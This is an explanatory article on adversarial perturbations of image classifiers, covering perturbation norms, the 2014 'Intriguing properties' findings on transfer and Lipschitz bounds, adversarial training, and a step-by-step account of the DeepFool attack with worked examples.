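# Adversarial perturbations of image classifiers: the 2014 findings, DeepFool, and robust and non-robust features

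## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is its size measured?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong label. An adversarial example is the input after the change. The best-known cases involve photographs and neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable weights set by training on labelled examples. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph of a whale beside an altered copy that a network labels "turtle", though a person sees a whale in both. The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which the field usually dates to 2014.

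Security engineers study adversarial examples because an attacker could use them to get past a malware detector or a face recognition system. Other researchers use them to learn about what a network responds to, by measuring the direction and length of the smallest change to an input that alters its label.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use "adversarial perturbation" only for the smallest change that alters the label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for any difference between an ordinary input and its adversarial counterpart. The broader definition is more convenient, and the smallest change can then be called the "minimal perturbation".

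### Images, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for colour. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The smallest change that an ordinary file can record is then 1/255. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so researchers can speak of distances between images and of boundaries near them.

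Most experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values each) in ten classes, with 10,000 of the images set aside for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet has about 14 million photographs (Yuan, He and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples*, 2017), and most work on it uses a subset with 1,000 classes.

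A classifier is a function that turns the list of pixel values x into one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores are equal. Suppose a network gives a picture 7.1 for "cat" and 6.8 for "dog". A perturbation only has to close this gap of 0.3 to reach the decision boundary, which it can do without making the picture look like a dog.

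The gradient shows which way to go. For each pixel value, take the rate at which a score rises as that value rises and all the others stay put. The list of these rates, as long as the image itself, is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, written ∇ₓf(x). For a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇ₓf(x) · δ,

where the dot means: multiply entry by entry and add up. For a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the gradient is simply the list of weights and is the same at every image. For a neural network it differs from image to image, and backpropagation, the procedure that drives ordinary training, computes it at little cost. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights; an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Many attacks use the gradient of the loss instead of a score. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a single number that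 is large when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability.

### Aims and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, such as "ostrich". For the same image, the smallest untargeted perturbation is never larger than the smallest targeted one, because every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one. An untargeted attack can therefore be built by running a targeted attack towards several classes and keeping the smallest perturbation, a common method that Yuan and colleagues mention.

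NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. If those outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trying nearby inputs. If they include only the label, the attacker can trace the decision boundary by trial and error, which NIST says typically takes recent methods fewer than 1,000 queries. White-box attacks are the most useful for measuring a network's robustness, since full access gives the best chance of finding a very small perturbation.

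An attacker without access to the target network's internals can instead train a substitute network, attack that, and submit the resulting images to the target. This often works. A perturbation made for one network is said to transfer when it also fools another. Transfer is hard to explain if these errors are accidents of one network's weights.

### Norms, and how to convert between them

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value. Changing one value by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 in both norms, but changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.5 gives 0.5 in l-infinity and 27.7 in l2. Some work also uses l1, the sum of the absolute changes, and l0, the number of values changed.

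For an image with n values, a perturbation's l2 length is between its l-infinity size and √n times that size. It reaches the upper limit when every value changes by the full amount. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 therefore gives an l2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

Szegedy and colleagues instead reported the root-mean-square distortion, which is the square root of the average squared change over the n pixels. This equals the l2 length divided by √n. Several of their MNIST classifiers had average distortions near 0.06. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and √784 is 28, so that corresponds to an l2 length of about 1.68. This is close to the 1.74 for CIFAR-10, but an MNIST image has about a quarter as many values, so the typical change per value is nearly twice as large.

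The table shows this for the MNIST figure and for the perturbation sizes that current benchmarks use, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists. The ImageNet rows assume the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Images (values each) | Size as reported | l2 length | Change per value if spread evenly, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784) | root-mean-square 0.06 | 1.68 | 15.3 |
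| CIFAR-10 (3,072) | l-infinity 8/255 | up to 1.74 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072) | l2 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet (150,528) | l-infinity 4/255 | up to 6.09 | 4 |
| ImageNet (150,528) | l2 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The two benchmark limits for CIFAR-10 are thus not equivalent. An l2 limit of 0.5 excludes most of the perturbations that an l-infinity limit of 8/255 permits, but it allows an attacker to change one value by half its range if the others stay the same, which the l-infinity limit forbids.

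In DeepFool, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the l2 length of the perturbation by that of the image, ‖r‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, and average this ratio over the test images. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the average was 0.0019, or about 0.2% of the image's length. Both lengths tend to grow with the number of pixels, so the ratio makes images of different resolution easier to compare. But it also depends on brightness, and halving every pixel value in the image doubles the ratio for the same perturbation. MNIST digits are mostly black, with an l2 length of roughly 9 if black is 0 and white is 1, so a ratio of 0.11 on MNIST means an l2 change of about 1.

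None of these norms measures how visible a perturbation is. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large l2 change that nobody would notice, while a change of the same l2 size concentrated in a small patch would be obvious. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the l-infinity norm and left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to future research. Researchers still use norms mainly because they are easy to compute and optimise.

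### How small a change, or how often a success?

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into two families by objective. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and researchers usually report the mean or median size over many images. A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation that causes the worst error without exceeding a maximum size ε, and researchers usually report the share of images on which it succeeds.

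If a perfect attack found the minimal perturbation for every image, the sizes of those perturbations would also give the success rate at any size ε, which is the share of images whose minimal perturbation is no larger than ε. Scionis and colleagues plot the complement, the share of images still classified correctly, against ε. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and falls as ε increases. Robust accuracy, the share still correct under the strongest attack tried at one fixed size, is a single point on the curve.

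Ranking networks at a single value of ε can be misleading. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the benchmark value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks shifted by at least five places in the l2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks shifted by at least two places in the l-infinity ranking. Nearly all of these networks had been trained to resist perturbations, and such rankings are meant to compare networks of this kind.

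Real attacks also do not always find the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, so the size they measure is an upper bound on the true minimum. When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy tends to be too high.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, argue that minimal perturbations get too much attention. A real attacker, they say, has no reason to stop just across the boundary and would use whatever changes are available to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. They accept minimal perturbations as a way to study a classifier's sensitivity, but to assess security they want to test it against perturbations up to a fixed maximum size, and to repeat the test for a range of maximum sizes. This distinction seems right, and it means that claims about where decision boundaries lie need different evidence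 from claims about how safe a system is.

### Evasion before deep learning

Biggio and Roli work in an older line of research, which they trace to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended the idea to nonlinear classifiers. Its method uses gradient descent to lower the input's "malicious" score. Whenever the altered input is farther than a maximum distance from the original, the method moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

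They first tried it on MNIST, against a linear support vector machine (an older type of classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible) trained on 100 digits. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, about 6.4 per pixel, and turned a "3" into an image that the classifier labelled a "7", although it looked only faintly like one. Yuan and colleagues remark that a person could easily spot the altered digits.

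The more practical test concerned malicious PDF files, which the classifiers recognised by counting keywords. Deleting content could break a file, so the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to defeat a linear support vector machine. Attacks computed on a substitute classifier, trained on just 100 files, did nearly as well. Small neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, an early example of a classifier appearing strong because the attack's search was weak. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient there was close to zero and the search stalled. Adding a term that pulled the altered files towards known harmless ones allowed the search to continue.

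Szegedy and colleagues found their perturbations independently and with a different aim. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to visualise what deep networks had learned, and expected that changing a label would require visible changes to the object or its background.

### Two attacks and a training method

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, needs only one gradient:

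x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Every pixel value moves by ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. If the loss were exactly linear around x, no other perturbation within the l-infinity limit ε would raise it more. The method is based on the view that networks are close to linear. It is quick, but it doesn't minimize the l2 length. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the l2 length can reach 7, about four times the 1.68 above. With this ε, 89.4% of the perturbed images fooled a maxout network, a type of neural network then in common use.

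Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller stride α and corrects after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Π is the projection that returns the image to the nearest point of the allowed region. For an l-infinity limit, it clips each value to within ε of its original. Mądry and colleagues started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than this procedure. The experiment supports the conjecture, though it cannot rule out rare, higher-loss perturbations that gradient-based searches miss.

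Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on unperturbed images small. Mądry and colleagues replace this with a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and their labels, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all those within 8/255 in l-infinity. In practice the inner maximum is a run of projected gradient descent against the current weights, and the outer minimum is an ordinary training update on the perturbed images that result. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a simpler objective that gave equal weight to clean images and fast-gradient-sign images. It cut the error of a maxout network on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. A very small loss in the min-max problem would guarantee correct labels throughout S,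 provided that the inner search really finds the maximum. The guarantee does not extend outside S, and Scionis and colleagues caution that a network robust to changes spread over the whole image may be considerably weaker against changes to a few pixels.

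## What did the 2014 "Intriguing properties" paper find?

Szegedy and colleagues reported two findings, one about what individual units in a network respond to and the other that adversarial examples exist. The second was much more influential. ICLR (2024), the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

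### Single units and random directions

A layer with n units turns an image x into n numbers, the units' activations, written together as φ(x). To find out what a unit responds to, researchers at the time often ran many images through the network and looked for what the images with the highest activations for that unit had in common. If those images all showed white flowers, they considered the unit a white-flower detector. This method assumes that single units are the right things to examine.

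The activation of unit i is φ(x) · eᵢ, where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and a 0 everywhere else. To test the assumption, Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a list of random numbers, v, and looked for the images with the highest φ(x) · v, a randomly weighted sum of all the activations in the layer. If only single units carried meaning, these images should look unrelated to one another.

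"Intriguing properties" found that individual units were no more meaningful than random directions in a layer's space of activations. The first test used MNIST and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. One unit picked out digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and another picked out diagonal straight strokes. Random directions picked out digits with a loop at the lower left, or with a round stroke at the top. AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, gave the same result. Its units picked out white flowers, postures, round spiky flowers, and round green or yellow objects, while random directions picked out white dogs, spread shapes, and dogs with brown heads. The paper concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's whole space of activations rather than in the individual units.

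The evidence for this is a set of captions that the researchers wrote under rows of images. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, slides from a November 2014 reading group, Cosma Shalizi (2019) objected that people are very good at finding themes that link random objects. He asked how much meaning people would read into a random collection of images of the same size, a control that the 2014 paper does not include.

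Shalizi's example of the habit was an experiment by Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, in *Human Rademacher Complexity*. They gave students a sheet of words or computer-generated shapes, each marked "A" or "B" at random, and told them to learn the categories. With five items on the sheet, nine out of ten participants came up with a rule. One thought the category depended on whether a shape "faces" downward, and another proposed "relates to motel service". With 40 items, about half the participants said they believed the labels were random. The students were explaining a division into two groups rather than what a single row of photographs had in common, but the experiment does show that a short list is easy to explain.

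A control with random images would matter because if people found equally good themes in those, the comparison would not be evidence about units or directions. If they didn't, random directions would carry meaning, but single units might still carry more. A random weighted sum of units can get its theme from just one of them. If some unit responds very strongly to white dogs and v happens to give it a large weight, images of white dogs will also score highest on v. Ryan Tibshirani, who was in Shalizi's audience, suggested that the images for single units might be more prototypical than those for random directions. Later work on overlapping features has reopened the question.

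### The search for a small perturbation

The second finding came from an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues wanted the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where f(x) is the predicted label and m is the number of pixel values. The last condition, the "box", keeps every value between black and white, so that the result is still an image. This is a targeted attack.

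The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward. A label either changes or it doesn't, so it has no useful gradient. The group therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The loss is computed for the target label l, not the correct label. The constant c sets how heavily a longer perturbation is penalised. For a fixed c, they minimised this sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, a version of a standard optimiser that uses its most recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. Then they checked the label, changed c and ran the optimiser again. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate the method with the squared l2 length in place of |r|, and note that c can be found by bisection or any other one-dimensional search.

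The original description mistakenly calls for the minimum c that produces the target label. Since c multiplies the perturbation's length, a tiny c barely penalizes length and gives a large perturbation. The shortest successful perturbation comes from the largest c that still produces the target label.

If the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, the penalty method would find the exact solution. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the optimiser can settle on a poor solution, and the perturbations it finds may be longer than necessary.

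### Ostriches, cars and digits

The best-known pictures in the paper show AlexNet classifying perturbed versions of ordinary photographs as "ostrich, *Struthio camelus*". The group chose the photographs at random and did not select among the results. Over 64 examples, the average root-mean-square distortion was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps of 1/255 per pixel value. At the usual ImageNet input size, this corresponds to an l2 length of about 2.5, a little under the current benchmark limit of 3.0. The group had to magnify the perturbations ten times to make them visible in print.

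The attack also worked on a network with about a billion weights, which other researchers had trained without labels on about ten million YouTube images. Szegedy and colleagues added a car classifier on top of the network's features, then perturbed pictures of cars until the classifier no longer recognised them. They report finding a very close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

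"Intriguing properties" reports attacks on six MNIST classifiers and the average distortion needed to reduce each one's accuracy on the training images to zero. Two were networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, whose activations rise smoothly from 0 to 1. These networks misclassified about 1.6% of the test images, and the attacks on them needed distortions of 0.058 and 0.065. Three others were linear classifiers with no hidden layers, and the attack on the most accurate of them needed a distortion of 0.062.

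One linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the deep networks, so adversarial examples require neither depth nor nonlinearity, although the paper's introduction presents them as a counter-intuitive property of deep networks. The other two linear classifiers were trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They were harder to fool, needing distortions of 0.10 and 0.14, but also less accurate, with test errors of 9.4% and 20% compared with 7.4% for the first.

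The group also added random Gaussian noise to the digits, to compare its effect with that of the adversarial perturbations. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. (Shalizi's slide gives the standard deviation as 0.1, which must be a misprint, since the sigmoid networks made no errors at that level.) This noise is about 16 times the size of the adversarial perturbations, which left the network they targeted with no correct answers. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size in fooling the classifier.

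### Transfer to other networks

The more surprising claim was that the perturbations transfer from one classifier to another. Szegedy and colleagues first tested this by passing each classifier's adversarial examples to the other five. Perturbations made for the larger sigmoid network raised the smaller one's error to 20.3%, and those made for the smaller one raised the larger one's to 6.6%. Noise of 0.1, a bigger change than either set of perturbations, caused no errors in either network.

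Other entries are weaker evidence of transfer. Perturbations made for the most accurate linear classifier caused errors of only 2% and 3.9% in the two sigmoid networks. The linear classifier with the strongest weight decay misclassified between 21% and 25% of the examples made for four of the other models, but its error on the unperturbed training images was already 21.2%. The perturbations also differed in size, which makes the entries harder to compare. Examples made for this same linear classifier transferred best to the sigmoid networks, causing errors of 47% and 48%, but they also had the largest distortion, 0.14. Size alone can't explain the result, however, because noise of 0.3 caused errors of only about 5%.

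All these classifiers had learned from the same images and might have shared a quirk of that sample, so the group ran a second experiment. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three sigmoid networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half, and network C from the second. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. The group then perturbed test images. They also enlarged each perturbation to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction.

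| Change to the test images | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Minimal, made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Minimal, made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Enlarged, made for A | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Enlarged, made for B | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
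| Enlarged, made for C | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At minimal size, perturbations transfer only weakly between the two halves. Those made for A gave C an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of the same size, and C misclassifies most of the digits in that 2.4% even without noise. The sample may also be small. All six transfer rates at minimal size are multiples of 1/256, allowing for rounding, so they probably come from 256 digits, and 5.9% would be 15 of them. Still, in all four comparisons between the halves, the perturbations caused more errors than the noise did.

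The enlarged perturbations are much better evidence of transfer between networks. With their directions unchanged, they gave C an error of 43%, while noise of equal size gave 2.7%. Minimal perturbations would transfer badly even if the networks were vulnerable in similar directions, because the search stops as soon as the image crosses the first network's decision boundary. If the second network's boundary lies slightly further out, the image falls short of it, and pushing further in the same direction takes it across.

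This is good evidence that adversarial perturbations are not just accidents of one training run or one set of training images, though the training images do affect how well they transfer. At a distortion of 0.1, transfer was 96% and 98% between A and B, which share their training images but differ in architecture, and 22% to 50% between networks trained on different halves. The two halves also come from the same collection of digits, so whatever the networks share could come from the data. Later researchers argued that it does, because the networks learn the same predictive features. "Intriguing properties" includes no MNIST results for convolutional networks. A distortion of 0.1 is an l2 length of 2.8, nearly a third of a typical digit's length, so these directions would be less useful to an attacker who needs the change to be invisible.

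### Lipschitz bounds

The paper also offers a way to measure how unstable a network could be. A function φ has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖φ(x) − φ(x + r)‖ ≤ L ‖r‖

holds for every x and r. It is the largest factor by which the function can stretch a distance. A network is a chain of layers, and if the first can stretch a distance by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together can stretch it by at most L₁ × L₂. Multiplying the layers' constants therefore gives an upper bound for the whole network. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, describe this as the first such bound for a neural network, as far as they know.

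It is fairly easy to bound how much each layer can stretch distances. A typical layer computes max(0, Wx + b), which multiplies the input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant b and sets negative results to zero. Adding b shifts every point equally, and setting negative numbers to zero never pushes two points further apart, so only W can stretch distances. The most it can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, which standard software can compute. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring activations, doesn't stretch distances either.

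For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues list bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. The product is about 793,000. They say instability can appear as early as the first layer, whose bound is above 1.

A product of layer bounds such as 793,000 is only an upper bound on how much the network can amplify a change in its input. Suppose one layer multiplies the first number in a pair by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch some vector tenfold, so the product of their bounds is 100. But together they return every pair unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most.

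In trained networks, the product of the layer bounds can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks with two-number inputs, where a grid search can closely approximate the constant. For a ten-layer network, the search gave 17.1, while the product of the layer bounds was 19,248. Grid search is infeasible for images, and Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP.

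In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) studied the convolutional layers of a version of AlexNet with different weights. The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds was about 2,510. They then computed how much the layers can stretch a very small change around each of 500 photographs, and the largest factor was 1.44. This local measurement is relevant to Shalizi's complaint that the Lipschitz explanation is unpersuasive because the constant describes the whole input space rather than the neighbourhood of an actual image.

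The same network had adversarial examples despite the small factor of 1.44. When Zou and colleagues moved 50 images in the direction of greatest stretch, the label changed after an l2 change of roughly 1% of the image's length. Another of their measurements may explain why. For a million random pairs of photographs, they compared the distance between the layers' outputs with the distance between the photographs. The largest ratio was 0.0073. Relative to its length, a small change in the worst direction can therefore move the output about 200 times as far as the difference between two ordinary photographs does, and a bound on L does not measure this contrast.

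Small bounds are another matter, because they rule adversarial examples out. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gives the exact condition. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin M. If

M ≥ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂,

the perturbation δ cannot put another class ahead. The √2 is there because the lead is a difference between two scores. If the list of scores moves by a distance d, the worst case is that the top score falls by d/√2 while the runner-up rises by d/√2, and the lead shrinks by √2 · d.

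No perturbation shorter than M/(√2 L) can change the label. If L = 1 and the lead M is 1, that is an l2 length of 0.71. If L = 793,000, even a lead of 10 guarantees the label only up to a length of about 0.000009. The perturbations that made the network label photographs as ostriches had a length of about 2.5, and the bound doesn't determine whether perturbations between those two lengths can change the label. Szegedy and colleagues also distinguished what the bound guarantees from what it leaves open, and noted that their analysis doesn't try to explain transfer.

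*Intriguing properties* suggested adding a penalty on each layer's bound during training. Researchers have since built networks whose layers keep the Lipschitz constant L small by design. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of this work and note that such a network needs only one forward pass to give its guarantee. For most of that time the method scaled poorly to ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report ImageNet networks with one to two billion weights and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. These networks improve the share of images whose label is provably correct under perturbations of l2 size 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind.

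### Rare but dense pockets

Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples are extremely improbable yet dense, "much like the rational numbers". This would explain how a network can do well on new images even though almost every one has a misclassified image right beside it. Rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, but a point picked at random is almost certain to be irrational. Similarly, adversarial examples might form low-probability "pockets" that test images never fall into and random sampling around an image rarely finds, although an optimiser can find them easily. The researchers added that they did not deeply understand how often such examples occur.

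The comparison with the rational numbers can't be literally true. Every interval around an irrational number contains rational numbers, however short the interval is. But the Lipschitz bound implies that if the correct class leads by any margin, the label can't change within some small ball around the image. The bound is still compatible with a looser claim, that misclassified regions lie near almost every image but fill only a small part of the space around it. The noise experiments fit this claim, since random changes seldom caused errors.

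The paper's figures also suggest that the misclassified regions are not as small and closed as the word "pocket" implies. Enlarging the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 left every image misclassified by the network it was made for, so the misclassified region extends well beyond the point where the search stopped. Goodfellow and colleagues soon argued that adversarial examples lie in broad, continuous regions, and later work measured the shape of the boundary directly.

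Shalizi had a simpler explanation. Training rewards a network for correct answers on the images it is given, and each of those images has large gaps around it. Training doesn't require the network to behave smoothly in those gaps, so the network is doing what it was designed to do. This explains why adversarial examples can exist, but not why two networks would go wrong in the same direction.

### Training on adversarial examples

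If training ignores the neighbourhood of each image, an obvious remedy is to add examples from that neighbourhood to the training set. Szegedy and colleagues compared this to hard-negative mining, a computer vision technique that finds the examples a model gets wrong and gives them more weight in the next round of training. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, mixed it with the original images and continually replaced part of the pool with new examples.

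With this method, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2% on MNIST. A network of this size gets about 1.6% with weight decay alone and around 1.3% with careful use of dropout, which switches off random units during training. The difference between 1.3% and 1.2% is about ten of the 10,000 test images.

The improvement came only when the group also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers and used them to train the layers above, with a separate pool of perturbed outputs for each layer. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the image. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the image was usually better when the hidden units' activations had no upper limit. The activations of these units grew until the perturbation no longer mattered.

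The figures measure ordinary test error, so they show that adversarial examples can help a network to generalise, but not whether the retrained network was any harder to fool. Shalizi wondered whether the procedure was just moving the adversarial examples around. Checking this would have required attacking the network again, with a full L-BFGS search for each image, repeated for several values of c. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the heavy computation was part of the reason nobody showed that the method could beat dropout on a leading benchmark.

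## How does DeepFool find a nearly smallest perturbation?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented DeepFool, an untargeted white-box attack, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016. It avoids the L-BFGS attack's repeated searches over the constant c. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image, calculates the distance to the decision boundary under that approximation, moves the image there, and repeats until the label changes.

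### A straight boundary between two classes

A classifier with two classes needs only one score, f(x). It gives one label if f(x) is positive and the other if it is negative, and the decision boundary is where f(x) = 0. If the classifier is linear, f(x) = w · x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The boundary is then a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions.

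To reach the hyperplane from an image x₀, a perturbation r has to bring the score to zero, so it must satisfy w · r = −f(x₀). Only the part of r that lies along w affects the score. Any part at right angles to w adds length for nothing, so the shortest solution is a multiple of w:

r = −f(x₀) w / ‖w‖₂².

Adding r moves the image straight to the nearest point on the hyperplane, its projection. The length of r is |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖₂, so a high score alone doesn't put an image far from the boundary. Doubling both w and b, for example, doubles every score but doesn't move the boundary.

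### A curved boundary

For a neural network, DeepFool applies the same formula to the linear approximation around the current image, with the gradient in place of w:

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²,

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ.

The new image is usually not quite on the real boundary, because the score does not change linearly with the image. DeepFool therefore computes a new gradient there and takes another step. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

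For example, suppose the input is a single number x and f(x) = x² − 2. We start from x = 2, where f is positive. The boundary is at √2, or about 1.4142.

- At x = 2, the score is 2 and the slope is 4. The step is −2/4 = −0.5, which leads to 1.5.
- At x = 1.5, the score is 0.25 and the slope is 3. The step is −0.0833, which leads to 1.4167.
- At x = 1.4167, the score is 0.0069 and the slope is 2.833. The step is −0.0025, which leads to 1.414216.

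The steps get very close to the boundary but never cross it, because the graph of x² − 2 curves upwards and each tangent line reaches zero slightly before the graph does. To cross it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. In the example, the total after two steps is −0.5833. Multiplying it by 1.02 gives −0.595, which moves x to 1.405, where f is negative and the label has changed.

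With one variable, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. An image has thousands of values but the boundary gives only one equation, so there are infinitely many solutions. DeepFool takes the shortest step that solves the linearised equation. Numerical analysts call this method the normal flow algorithm. *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems* (Walker and Watson, 1990) analyses its convergence from starting points near a solution. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives a convergence result for two-class classifiers, in which the steps converge to the boundary if the image is close enough to it and the gradient around the image isn't too small and doesn't change too quickly.

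### Many classes

With more than two classes, the current class has a separate boundary with each of the others. If the classifier is linear, these boundaries are hyperplanes, and together they bound the region where the classifier assigns the current label. This region is a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, though it may be open on some sides. The shortest path out of the region crosses the nearest face, so DeepFool only has to compute the distance to each hyperplane and choose the smallest.

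For a network the faces are curved, and DeepFool replaces them with flat approximations that it recomputes at every step:

1. Start from the original image x₀ and record its label, a.
2. At the current image xᵢ, compute two things for every other class k: the score gap gₖ = fₖ(xᵢ) − fₐ(xᵢ), and the gradient of that gap, vₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇fₐ(xᵢ).
3. Estimate the distance to each rival's boundary as |gₖ| / ‖vₖ‖₂, and choose the class m for which it is smallest.
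4. Move the image by rᵢ = |gₘ| vₘ / ‖vₘ‖₂².
5. If the label is still a, go back to step 2.
6. Otherwise, add up all the steps and multiply the sum by 1.02.

The nearest rival can change from one round to the next, and it need not be the class with the second-highest score. Suppose an image has two pixel values, x = (0, 0), and three classes have the scores

A = 0, B = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, C = x₁ − 3.

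At (0, 0) the scores are 0, −10 and −3, so the label is A and the runner-up is C. But B's score rises much faster as the image changes. The gap to B is 10 and its gradient, (3, 4), has length 5, so B's boundary is at a distance of 10/5 = 2. The gap to C is only 3, but its gradient, (1, 0), has length 1, so C's boundary is at a distance of 3. DeepFool chooses B and moves by

r = (10/25) × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6).

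At that point A and B both score 0, and C scores −1.8. Multiplying by 1.02 gives (1.224, 1.632), where B scores 0.2 and wins. The classifier is linear, so a single round finds the exact minimum.

The six steps leave some details to the implementation. In the example with x² − 2, step 5 would repeat forever in exact arithmetic, because the label never changes. *deepfool.py*, a Python implementation on GitHub, applies the factor of 1.02 before every label test and stops after at most 50 rounds. By default, it considers only the ten highest-scoring classes. On ImageNet, this means computing ten gradients per round instead of 1,000, but it can miss a nearer class with a low score, such as B in a larger version of the example.

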